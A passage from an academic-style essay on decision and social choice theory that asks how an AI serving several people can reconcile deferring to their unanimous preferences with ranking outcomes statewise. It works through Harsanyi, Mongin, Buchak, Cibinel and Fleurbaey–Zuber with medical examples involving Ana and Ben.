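Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the AI should carry out its plan. Cara benefits from having had a real chance even though she lost, and giving the kidney to Ana after all would take that benefit away, because the toss would no longer have decided anything. The argument for inconsistency assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and they accept this only if the outcomes include the chances people had. Their reply is convincing if chances have value in themselves, but someone who thinks a chance matters only for what it may bring will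 see no reason to give up the extra 0.02.

An ex-ante egalitarian AI faces the same difficulty when Ana and Ben both ask for the toss instead of the treatment. Suppose Ana wins, but the AI can still cancel the transplant and treat both patients. It now compares 1 with 1.34 and cancels. Ana and Ben could predict this, so asking for the toss would get them only 0.45 each. To give them what they both wanted, the AI has to stick to the toss after seeing the result, when Ben no longer wants it to.

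### Garrabrant's married couple

In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Garrabrant (2022) defends this kind of commitment as rational. His rule takes the geometric mean of people's expected utilities, which for two people is the square root of the product. The toss scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the option of treating both scores 0.45, and a direct gift scores 0. An AI using the rule would agree with Diamond and also defer to Ana and Ben when they both want the toss. It would violate statewise dominance, because it would choose the toss over treating both even though the toss always leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), each of which scores 0 as a sure outcome.

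In Garrabrant's own example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They plan to go to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

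Some invented utilities show how this can happen. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 0.6 and Boston and California at 0.4 each, while Bob values Atlanta at 0.1, Boston at 0.3 and California at 1. Without California, the product of their utilities is 0.06 for Atlanta and 0.12 for Boston, so they choose Boston. With an 80% chance of California, Alice's and Bob's expected utilities are 0.44 and 0.82 if Atlanta is the fallback, and 0.40 and 0.86 if Boston is. The products are about 0.36 and 0.34, so Atlanta becomes the better fallback.

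This violates the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which says that adding the same chance of a third result to two options shouldn't change which one someone prefers. A critic might expect the couple to lose money as a result, because once the offer falls through, someone could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they keep to the plan they made when California was still possible and still count how well Bob would have done in California.

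Bob, however, ends up with neither the job nor the city he wanted, and his utility is 0.1 while Alice's is 0.6. Boston would have given them 0.3 and 0.4. Anyone who cares about equal outcomes will think the couple should move to Boston, and that Bob's good prospects a week earlier don't compensate him for living in Atlanta.

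## Why do they conflict when people hold different beliefs?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the states. Suppose instead that Ana puts the probability of E at 0.9 and Ben puts it at 0.1, perhaps because they trust different doctors. The experimental intervention R fully helps Ana if the disease works by E and fully helps Ben if it doesn't, so each expects to be the one who recovers. Ana's expected utility from R is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Ben's is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1, which is also 0.9. The safe intervention S gives each a utility of 0.6 for certain, so both prefer R.

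An AI that adds up utilities ranks the two interventions the other way round:

| | Total if the disease works by E | Total if it does not | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The AI considers S's outcome better in both states, so by statewise dominance it must choose S. But both patients prefer R, so ex ante deference requires the AI to choose R, and no option satisfies both requirements.

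The AI's own opinion about the disease makes no difference to its choice. Even an AI as confident in E as Ana would choose S, because it would expect R to help her and do nothing for Ben. The AI can also tell that the patients' expectations are wrong without knowing which of them is mistaken, because together they expect 1.8 from R, which will deliver 1.

### Where the conflict comes from

As long as each person respects statewise dominance, an AI can follow both agreement about options and agreement about outcomes without having to choose between them. Suppose everyone prefers option f's outcome to option g's in every state. By statewise dominance, each person then prefers f to g, whatever probabilities they assign to the states, so they can't all prefer g to f.

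The conflict arises because the AI also ranks outcomes on which people disagree. If the disease works by E, Ana prefers R's outcome, (1, 0), and Ben prefers S's, (0.6, 0.6). The AI sides with Ben because his gain of 0.6 is larger than Ana's loss of 0.4. If the disease doesn't work by E, the AI sides with Ana for the same reason. It therefore prefers S's outcome in both cases, so by statewise dominance it prefers S, although neither patient does.

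An AI could avoid the conflict by refusing to rank outcomes whenever people disagree about them. Statewise dominance would then not apply to R and S, and the AI could give the patients what they want. But it could not rank a full recovery for Ana above a barely noticeable improvement for Ben, since each patient would prefer their own benefit. An AI that serves several people will often face such choices.

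### A proof that does not rely on adding up utilities

The AI doesn't have to add up utilities for the conflict to arise. In Diamond's case, an AI that respects statewise dominance and treats the two people alike has to be indifferent between the coin toss and a direct gift. The same two conditions lead to a contradiction here. Suppose that the AI considers (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, and that it can choose between these options:

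| | Disease works by E | Disease does not work by E | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| g | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Option f has the same results as R. It benefits each person in the state that person thinks likely, and g does the reverse.

1. Ana and Ben both prefer f to g, so under ex ante deference the AI must prefer f.
2. If the disease works by E, the AI compares (1, 0) with (0, 1) and is indifferent.
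3. If it doesn't, the AI compares (0, 1) with (1, 0) and is again indifferent.
4. By statewise dominance, the AI must therefore be indifferent between f and g, which contradicts the first step.

An indifferent AI could still pick f to please the patients, so the contradiction may look harmless. It is harder to dismiss if f has a side effect that leaves each person 0.1 worse off in either state. With this change, f yields (0.9, −0.1) or (−0.1, 0.9). Each person expects 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80 from f and 0.10 from g, so both still strongly prefer f.

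Both also prefer (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1), so under ex post deference the AI does too. Since it considers (0, 1) as good as (1, 0), it ranks g's outcome higher if the disease works by E and, by the same reasoning, if the disease doesn't. The AI must therefore choose g, which each patient thinks is worth an eighth as much as f.

The proof holds whatever the AI itself believes, however it weighs good states against bad ones, and however much it cares about equality. For example, it applies to an AI that adds up the square roots of people's utilities and to one that considers only the worst-off person.

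The proof does not require the AI to treat Ana and Ben alike. Suppose it gives Ana's utility a weight of 0.8 and Ben's a weight of 0.2. It then considers (0.25, 0) as good as (0, 1), because each is worth 0.2, so Ana's benefit can be 0.25 instead of 1 in both options. She expects 0.225 from f and 0.025 from g, while Ben's expectations and the rest of the proof stay the same. The proof fails if the AI would never trade a gain for one of them against a gain for the other, for example because it gives one of them no weight.

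### How much disagreement does the conflict need?

Both patients prefer R to S only if Ana's probability of E is above 0.6 and Ben's is below 0.4. If S were worth only 0.51 to each, probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 would be enough. Each would expect 0.52 from R, but their combined total would be 1 under R and 1.02 under S.

The comparison of f with g only requires Ana to think E is more likely than not and Ben to think it is less likely than not. Even this isn't necessary if the AI's options can also depend on a random device whose odds everyone accepts. Suppose Ana's probability of E is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8. A spinner has a 60% chance of landing on red, and both believe it is unrelated to the disease. Ana's probability that E is true and the spinner lands on red is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

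Now let f benefit Ana if both things happen and benefit Ben otherwise, and let g do the reverse. Ana expects 0.54 from f and 0.46 from g, while Ben expects 0.52 and 0.48. Both prefer f, although its outcome is always one that the AI considers exactly as good as g's. A different spinner would do the same for any other gap between their beliefs. (If both thought E unlikely, the options could depend on E being wrong.)

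So an AI that might face any pair of options is sure to avoid the conflict only if people's probabilities are identical. But smaller disagreements make the conflict less serious. In the original case, each patient expected to lose 0.8 when the AI refused to favor f, whereas with the spinner Ana expects to lose 0.08 and Ben 0.04.

Opposed beliefs don't always produce a conflict. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one person gives the first of two states a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. A gamble yields the two people utilities of (20, −10) in the first state and (−10, 20) in the second, while the alternative yields 0 for both. Each person expects 8 from the gamble, so both prefer it. An AI that adds up utilities would also choose the gamble, since the total is 10 in either state, but one that looks only at the worst-off person would refuse it. Mongin and Pivato use the example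 to illustrate *spurious unanimity*, or agreement on an option for opposed reasons.

### What the theorems add

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied groups that combine their members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, their values into one set of utilities, then maximise expected utility. They required that the group adopt any belief all its members share, and that its choices be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no available option is better for some members and worse for none, in the members' own judgement. They proved that the group can meet these requirements only if it takes its beliefs from a single member. This rules out averaging members' beliefs, such as Ana's 0.9 and Ben's 0.1, as a general method.

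Adopting one person's beliefs doesn't by itself stop an AI from overruling both patients. If the AI uses Ana's probability of 0.9 but gives both patients' utilities equal weight, it still scores R at 1 and S at 1.2, so it chooses S even though both patients prefer R.

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) assumes that everyone satisfies Savage's axioms, including the observer who chooses for the group. The observer has to follow one person under some technical restrictions and a weak unanimity condition, and there is no solution under a stronger condition.

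A later paper by Mongin, *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives an especially clear result for two people. It illustrates the problem with an insurer who asks experts to rank possible insurance policies but doesn't know how to find out their probabilities. He has only their preferences to go on, much like an AI that learns from people's choices. Applied to Ana, Ben and an AI, the result has these assumptions:

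- All three maximise expected utility, and each ranks outcomes in the same way whatever the state.
- Ana and Ben assign different probabilities to the states.
- Neither person's utility function is just a rescaled or reversed version of the other's.
- If both prefer one option to another, so does the AI.

The AI must therefore adopt both the probabilities and the utilities of one of the two people. If the AI must also prefer an option whenever one person prefers it and the other is indifferent, even copying one person violates this requirement, so the assumptions contradict each other.

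The algebra shows why there are so few ways out. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the unanimity condition implies that the AI's value for an option is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. With weights α and β, and leaving out the constant, the sum for Ana and Ben is:

U(f) = [0.9α · u₁(f(E)) + 0.1β · u₂(f(E))] + [0.1α · u₁(f(not E)) + 0.9β · u₂(f(not E))]

The first bracket covers the state in which the disease works by E, and the second covers the other state. For the AI to maximise expected utility with a single ranking of outcomes, each bracket must be a probability multiplied by the same utility function. But with equal weights, Ana's utility counts nine times as much as Ben's in the first bracket and one ninth as much in the second.

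Mongin and Pivato's sketch of the proof shows when the formula does work. If one of the weights is 0, only one person's terms remain. If both people have the same probabilities, the probabilities factor out, which gives Harsanyi's theorem again. If both have the same utilities, the utilities factor out instead. For example, if two doctors want exactly the same thing for a patient but disagree about the disease, an AI advising them could use a weighted average of their probabilities and never go against a preference they share.

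This limits an argument for building AI systems that maximise a weighted sum of human utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that writers on AI alignment often justify this design with Harsanyi's theorem and the principle that an AI should respect unanimous preferences over uncertain outcomes. They add in a footnote that the theorem also requires common beliefs. When people's beliefs differ, the principle counts against the design, because an AI that maximises a fixed sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities will sometimes do what neither of them wants.

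### Ways around the theorems

With three or more people, the AI can sometimes respect every unanimous preference without copying anyone. Suppose that Ana's sister wants exactly what Ana wants but puts the probability of E at 0.1, while Ben now puts it at 0.5. An AI that uses 0.5 and counts Ana's utility twice gives every option a value equal to the sum of all three people's expected utilities, so it never goes against a preference they all share. But this depends on the coincidence that Ben's probability equals the average of the sisters' probabilities. Mongin's technical restrictions exclude cases like this by requiring each person to have some interest that the others don't share.

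Giving up expected utility doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato point out that the impossibility remains even if the AI is only required to respect statewise dominance. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) keeps expected utility and requires only a minimal form of unanimity. Its rules combine people's values by a weighted sum and their beliefs by a geometric average, so that the group updates its beliefs correctly when it learns something new. With equal weights on the two patients' utilities, such a rule would still choose S, because the total from R is 1 whatever the probability of E.

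The AI could also be allowed to rank outcomes differently in different states. There can be good reasons for this: Mongin and Pivato suggest that an observer who usually cares about how income is distributed might stop caring if global warming had nearly destroyed life on earth. If an AI maximised the sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, its ranking would also vary with the state. It would value R's outcome at 0.9 and S's at 0.6 whether or not the disease works by E, so it could choose R without going against its own ranking in either state.

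Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if the ranking may vary without limit, but he doesn't consider this a real solution. We could no longer infer the AI's beliefs from its choices, because a weight of 0.9 on Ana's recovery could come from a probability of 0.9 and a value of 1, or from a probability of 0.5 and a value of 1.8. When he adds assumptions that determine the probabilities, he gets similar impossibility results, but they need stronger conditions and may hold for only some of the states.

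This objection may matter less to an AI's designers, who might know its probabilities without inferring them from its choices. The more serious difficulty is that if the disease works by E, the AI would count Ana's recovery nine times as heavily as Ben's simply because she had expected it to. That is an odd way to decide whose recovery matters more, though it would be a reasonable way to settle a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) finds that when an AI serves people with different beliefs, its policy can be Pareto optimal only if it changes their priority in much this way as it makes observations.

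People might also be unsure of their probabilities. In one model, each person has a range of probabilities and prefers an option only if it does better at every probability in the range. If Ana's range for E is 0.7 to 0.95 and Ben's is 0.05 to 0.3, both still prefer R to S. If the ranges are 0.4 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.6, neither definitely prefers R. Ana and Ben can't both definitely prefer R when their ranges overlap, because no single probability makes R better for both of them.

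*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon for a model in which the planner and each person have their own range of probabilities. The planner can give everyone's utilities positive weight only if all the people's ranges overlap. This condition looks much easier to meet than one requiring identical beliefs.

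However, Nakamura finds that the overlap is not enough if people consider some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. In his model, a person can judge one option at least as good as another even if it does somewhat worse under a less plausible probability, and they tolerate a larger shortfall the less plausible that probability is. The planner can give everyone positive weight only if at least one set of probabilities is among the most plausible for every person.

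Suppose that Ana considers 0.51 the most plausible probability of E and Ben considers 0.49 the most plausible, while both regard nearby values as almost as plausible. Both may refuse a large bet on E, because the less plausible values then matter. But if the bet is small enough, they can tolerate the possible shortfalls, so Ana may bet on E and Ben against it. If each also loses a tiny amount by taking the bet, their total utility is lower whether or not E happens, and an AI that adds up utilities must reject a bet that both want to make.

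## Why do they conflict when people differ in their attitude to risk?

Harsanyi's theorem reconciles the two kinds of deference when people share probabilities, but only if they also maximise expected utility. People who follow another rule can disagree about what to do even when they agree on how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. In *What we together risk* (2021), the narrator wants to turn back and a companion, Alex, wants to go on, although they agree on both.

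People with different attitudes to risk can also agree on an option that an AI considers worse in every state. Suppose the AI has one dose each of two drugs to give to Ana and Ben. The mild drug always brings a partial recovery. The strong drug has a 50% chance of bringing a full recovery and otherwise does nothing, and everyone accepts these odds. Option f gives Ana the mild drug and Ben the strong one, while option g does the reverse.

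| | Heads: the strong drug works | Tails: it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| f | Ana 1, Ben 2 | Ana 1, Ben 0 |
| g | Ana 2, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |

The numbers stand for *welfare*, meaning how well off each person ends up, regardless of their attitude to gambles. They are not utilities like the ones Li constructs, which already include people's caution about gambles.

Ana is cautious and wants the mild drug, while Ben likes to take chances and wants the strong one, so both prefer f. An AI that adds up welfare ranks the options equally, since the total is 3 on heads and 1 on tails either way. Whether an AI could do better by adding up something else depends on what Ana's caution consists of, which decision theorists explain in two ways.

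### A curved utility function

In expected utility theory, Ana avoids the strong drug because each further unit of welfare adds less to her utility. If her utility is the square root of her welfare, the first unit adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41, so the strong drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71 for her, against 1 for the mild drug. If Ben's utility is the square of his welfare, his first unit adds 1 and his second adds 3, so the strong drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2 for him, against 1 for the mild drug.

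An AI that adds up these utilities ranks f above g, as both patients do. On heads, f scores 1 + 4 = 5 and g scores 1.41 + 1 = 2.41. On tails, both options score 1. The averages are 3 for f and 1.71 for g, which are also the sums of the patients' expected utilities. There is no conflict because the AI ranks outcomes by the same utilities that determine the patients' choices.

An AI that adds up welfare has no such protection. Suppose the hospital has already prepared g, and switching to f would delay both treatments and slightly reduce each patient's welfare. If the reduction is small enough, both patients still prefer f. But total welfare is now lower under f whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the AI must choose g.

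This seems to favour adding up utilities, but doing so lets attitudes to risk affect choices that involve no risk. If the AI had to decide who would recover fully and who partially, it would favour Ben, by a total utility of 5 to 2.41, because he likes to gamble. Rescaling his utilities wouldn't remove the bias. To treat the patients alike, the AI would have to count each unit of welfare equally for both, but Ana's first and second units add 1 and 0.41 while Ben's add 1 and 3, so no single multiplier makes both pairs match.

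Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, calls theories with this feature the Risk-Priority View. In his example, one person is neutral about risk, so their utility equals their welfare. The other is averse to risk and has utilities of 3, 5 and 8 for 2, 5 and 10 units of welfare. If an AI can help only one of them and maximizes total utility, it would give a benefit of 10 units to the neutral person and a benefit of 2 units to the averse one. It would be indifferent about who gets 5. Many people will find this strange, since in each case both people would gain the same amount of welfare and no risk is involved.

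### Buchak's rule

On Buchak's account, Ana may value the second unit of welfare as much as the first and still dislike gambles, because she gives less weight to the chance of doing well. Each person has a function r that turns the probability p of a better result into a weight, from r(0) = 0 up to r(1) = 1. If a gamble yields a better result with probability p and a worse one otherwise, its risk-weighted expected utility is:

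REU = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

The person starts from the worse result and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by its weight. With more than two results, they add each further improvement in the same way, using the weight for the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A person whose r(p) is below p is averse to risk even if their utility function is a straight line. *What we together risk* mentions a similar theory, the economist John Quiggin's rank-dependent decision theory.

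In this example, utility equals welfare for both patients. Ana weights the better result by the square of its probability, so a probability of one half gets a weight of 0.25. Ben uses the square root instead, which gives a weight of about 0.71.

| | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 + 0.71 × 2 = 1.41 | 1 |

Both prefer f, so ex ante deference requires the AI to prefer it too. But its total is the same as g's on heads and on tails, so statewise dominance requires indifference. Now suppose that the delay caused by switching to f costs each patient 0.1:

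| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, with the delay | 0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 + 0.71 × 2 = 1.31 |
| g | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The AI ranks g's outcome higher whichever way the coin lands, so it must give each patient the drug that the other one wants.

As with opposed beliefs, this happens to any AI that treats the two patients alike, whether or not it adds up welfare and whatever its own attitude to risk.

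The AI could instead add up the patients' risk-weighted values. It would then score f at 2.21 and g at 1.5 and choose f, as the patients want, even though it ranks f's outcome below g's in both states. The order of adding over people and averaging over states now matters, because Ana and Ben each replace the probability of heads with a different weight.

The conflict can arise even if Ben doesn't enjoy risk. Suppose he maximises expected utility, so the strong drug is worth 1 to him, and suppose the mild drug brings only 0.8. Ana still prefers the mild drug, by 0.8 to 0.5, and Ben now prefers the strong one, by 1 to 0.8. The outcomes of f and g still differ only in who gets which result. Whenever a gamble is worth more to one person than to the other, some guaranteed amount between the two values produces the same conflict. The combined gain that Ana and Ben expect from f equals the difference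 between the values they put on the strong drug, so little is at stake when their attitudes differ only slightly.

The AI can't compromise between Ana's attitude to risk and Ben's without violating at least one of two natural requirements: society should become more averse to risk when its members do, and it should prefer one risky prospect to another if everybody does. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, finds that as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same, a society that meets both requirements must always copy the risk preference of one particular individual. Mongin found a similar result for beliefs.

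Cibinel traces cases like the one with the two drugs to Broome and to Simon Blessenohl, whose *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) contains a general result. As Cibinel restates it, Blessenohl assumes that people may reasonably differ in their attitudes to risk, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who gets which level of welfare. No way of ranking options for a group can then respect both unanimous preferences and statewise dominance. The result also applies to utilitarians, who faced no such conflict in Harsanyi's setting. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), an earlier article by Cibinel, presents the result as a dilemma in which we must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse.

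### The same problem with one person

One might blame the conflict on the patients' rivalry, since on heads they compete for the better result. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that a similar problem arises without any rivalry. They evaluate how well off one person is at a time, and they allow comparisons between people with different attitudes. An evaluator can ask, for example, whether a cautious person who takes the strong drug is better off than a bold person who takes the mild one. They would like the answers to meet three conditions:

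- If one person's situation is at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good overall.
- Between two prospects for the same person, the evaluator follows that person's expected utility.
- If two people rank all certain outcomes in the same way, the same certain outcome leaves them equally well off.

No ranking meets all three. To see why, suppose a third patient, Dan, is indifferent between the two drugs, while Ana prefers the mild one. Both always prefer more welfare to less, so they rank outcomes the same way when no risk is involved.

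1. If the strong drug works, Ana and Dan would each have 2, and by the third condition they would be equally well off. If it fails, they would each have 0 and again be equally well off.
2. By the first condition, taking the strong drug is therefore as good for Ana as for Dan.
3. By the same reasoning, taking the mild drug is as good for Ana as for Dan.
4. The two drugs are equally good for Dan, so they must be equally good for Ana. But she prefers the mild one, which violates the second condition.

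This proof uses curved utility functions and doesn't need Buchak's rule, so returning to expected utility doesn't help an AI that ignores attitudes to risk when it ranks outcomes.

Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the result to groups, using a very cautious form of ex ante deference that applies only when people would be as well off as one another in every state. The impossibility remains, so an AI could run into it even if it overruled people whenever a gamble might leave them unequal.

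Of the ways to avoid the conflict, they like giving up the first condition least. The evaluator would then have to rank prospects by their *certainty equivalents*. A prospect's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a person likes exactly as much as the prospect. In their example, one person is equally likely to earn 10,000 or 40,000, and another is equally likely to earn 9,000 or 37,000 in the same two states. The first person's utility is the square root of income, which gives a certainty equivalent of 22,500. The second person is neutral about risk and has a certainty equivalent of 23,000. The evaluator would therefore rank the second person's situation higher, even though the first person would earn more in either state.

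The same reasoning would support an education programme that made future people less averse to risk but left them poorer whatever happened. Their certainty equivalents might rise, so an evaluator would plan the programme despite knowing that it would look harmful and deserve cancelling once the outcome was clear.

Fleurbaey and Zuber regard two ways of resolving the conflict as reasonable and don't choose between them. One drops the third condition and treats risk-averse people as worse off even when there is no risk. If Ana and Ben both recovered fully, the AI would consider Ana less well off than Ben because she is more cautious. By scaling people's utilities in this way, the AI could keep statewise dominance and fully respect people's attitudes to risk.

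Cibinel gives an argument against the view that aversion to risk itself lowers a person's welfare. Suppose that you care only about the welfare of a certain person who is in pain. Learning that they are averse to risk and in less pain would plainly be better news than learning that they enjoy risk and are in more pain. But if aversion to risk lowered their welfare, some difference in pain would make the two equally good. Cibinel admits that the argument isn't conclusive, but it is hard to see why someone in less pain should count as no better off because of how they feel about gambles they aren't taking.

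The other way to avoid the conflict is to weaken the second condition. The evaluator then uses a utility function that respects how people rank outcomes that are certain but not how they feel about risk. An AI that did this would defer ex post but not ex ante. If Ana is very cautious and the AI is neutral about risk, it will greatly overrate dangerous gambles on her behalf. Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge that ignoring people's attitudes to risk seems disrespectful unless there is a reason to distrust those attitudes. They know of no theory of which attitude the evaluator should use, though they suggest combining people's attitudes or being neutral about risks to welfare.

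### Is welfare all that matters?

Cibinel keeps welfare separate from attitudes to risk, and questions *welfarism*, the idea that only welfare affects how good an outcome is. He limits ex ante deference to cases where it is hardest to resist. In these cases, everyone, including whoever makes the choice, has the same evidence and beliefs, and people know what is good for them and have rational preferences about risk. An AI that overruled them could not claim to know more than they do. Cibinel also assumes that more than one attitude to risk is reasonable, since none seems better than all others at serving a person's interests.

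His first theorem doesn't require Ana and Ben to differ from each other at all. In his example, one medicine fully cures either the first patient or the second with equal probability, and another gives both half the benefit:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Safe medicine | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

If both patients weight the better result by the square root of p, the gamble is worth 7.1 to each and they want it. If both weight it by p², the gamble is worth 2.5 and they want the safe medicine. Ex ante deference requires the AI to rank the options as the patients do in each case. Cibinel assumes that one option can be better than another only if its outcome is better in at least one state. An AI that treats people with the same attitude alike considers (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, so it must rank both above (5, 5) for the bold patients and below (5, 5) for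 the cautious ones. The welfare in the outcomes is the same for both pairs of patients, so the ranking must depend on something besides welfare.

This is a problem for any AI that applies the same welfare formula to everyone it serves. If it adds up welfare, it is indifferent between the two medicines, although each pair prefers one of them. If it adds up the square roots of welfare or considers only the worst-off person, it follows the cautious patients' preference but overrules the bold patients'.

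Rejecting welfarism isn't enough to solve the problem. Cibinel's second theorem uses the case of the mild and strong drugs and is closely related to Blessenohl's result. If an AI defers ex ante and its ranking of options fits its ranking of outcomes, it cannot do both of the following:

- treat people alike in choices without risk, whatever their attitudes to risk;
- regard two outcomes as equally good whenever everyone has the same welfare in both.

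The Risk-Priority View gives up ex ante deference, while what Cibinel calls the Unanimity Rule gives up ex post deference. Under the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another only if nobody prefers the other, and the AI ranks an outcome by the option that led to it. If Ana and Ben both prefer f to g, everything that can follow from f is better than everything that can follow from g. This respects their choice but ignores how they fare. If everyone wanted a gamble and it ended badly for all of them, the AI would rank that result above even the happiest outcome of the option they turned down. Cibinel rejects the rule for this reason.

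A less extreme proposal in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* takes account of people's complaints. If the strong drug fails under f, Ben has nothing, but he wanted to take that risk. If it fails under g, Ana has nothing after a risk she didn't want, so she seems to have a stronger complaint than Ben.

Suppose that the AI subtracts 0.5 for Ana's complaint. On tails, g's total falls from 1 to 0.5, which is below the 0.8 that f yields even with the delay. The AI then no longer ranks g's outcome higher in every state, and if it averages the totals it prefers f by 1.8 to 1.75. (The figure of 0.5 is invented, and a penalty below 0.4 would not be enough.)

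Like Broome's reply to Diamond, this makes the history of an outcome part of the outcome. Some outcomes then cannot be produced for certain, since nobody can complain about an unwanted risk if there was no risk. Blessenohl's proof requires options that yield such outcomes for certain, and Cibinel thinks someone who cares about autonomy may reasonably deny that those options exist.

Cibinel leans towards giving up welfarism, but he doesn't say which of the two remaining conditions should go with it. He reports that Mogensen, in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, blames consequentialism more broadly. Mogensen takes results of this kind to show that the reason for respecting people's preferences between gambles, in the context of Buchak's theory, doesn't fit with judging options by their consequences.

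Someone who wants to keep welfarism could instead reject ex ante deference, or deny that there are amounts of welfare independent of people's choices between gambles. They could also insist that only one attitude to risk is reasonable. If that attitude were neutrality, an AI built on this view would treat Ana's caution as a mistake, even though she is right about the odds and about what each drug would do for her.

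## Which kind of deference should give way?

When Ana and Ben both ask for the experimental intervention R, and an AI ranks the outcome of the safe intervention S higher in every state, the AI has to break one of the two requirements. Economists and philosophers have long argued about which one should give way. Most of them had governments or doctors in mind, and some of their arguments don't carry over to every AI.

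### The case for doing what everyone asks

Ana and Ben are adults, they want the same thing, and the treatment affects nobody else. If the AI gives them S instead, it isn't protecting either of them from the other, and each thinks the refusal reduces their expected benefit by a third. It would be odd for a system built to serve them to refuse them both.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) describe, and then reject, a justification that someone who follows a shared preference could give to each person. The decision-maker could say that they considered only that person's interests, weighed the possible gain against the possible loss on the information they had, and took the gamble for that person's sake. An AI that tossed a coin for the kidney, instead of treating both patients, could say this to Ana and to Ben. It couldn't say quite the same about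 R, because no single probability of E makes R better for both. It would have to tell each of them that it had relied on that person's own estimate of E's probability.

Consent seems to be a stronger reason, but it supports something slightly different from ex ante deference. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes what people prefer from what they decide. Voters may elect a candidate unanimously even though many of them vote tactically against their own favourite. The vote gives the candidate a democratic mandate, even though the voters don't all prefer that candidate. Similarly, the AI has Ana and Ben's consent if they read about both interventions and sign a request for R, but not if it merely predicts from their past choices that both would prefer R. Ex ante deference treats the two cases alike, so consent justifies it only when people have actually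 asked for the option.

Mongin thinks shared preferences have little authority by themselves. If he prefers reading to exercise, it doesn't follow that he should read instead of exercising, or that libraries should get more money, and he sees no reason for this to change when everybody shares his preference. People's preferences can also go against their own good, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking. Mongin concludes that whoever decides for a group has to look at why its members prefer what they do.

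### Agreement for opposed reasons

Mongin illustrates the danger of ignoring people's reasons with a story about a bridge. A poor country with old crafts and traditional farming borders a fast-growing, modern one, and an international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of the poor country agree. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life disappears, which they would welcome. The others love their traditions and think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient without threatening those traditions. Everyone wants the bridge, but whichever group is right about its effects, the other will get something it didn't want.

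This is spurious unanimity, and Mongin argues that the organisation should give it no weight. Anyone who decides for others needs reasons, and a preference alone is not a reason. A decision-maker who wants to defer to people can draw only on their preferences and their reasons for them. When those reasons are opposed, the decision-maker needs some way to choose between them, and the fact that everyone wants the bridge doesn't provide one.

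*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, but either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. If both are 90% confident of winning, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, and their expected utilities add up to 0.8. But whoever wins, their combined utility will be 1 − 5 = −4.

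Ana and Ben make the same kind of error about R on a smaller scale. Economists are still looking for narrower unanimity conditions that avoid such cases, as in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025).

But these examples aren't enough to establish ex post deference. Mongin says that spurious unanimity doesn't commit the observer to the opposite preference either. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, and they say explicitly that they aren't arguing against letting it take place. An AI that accepted this would no longer have to prefer R, but it would still need a reason to prefer S.

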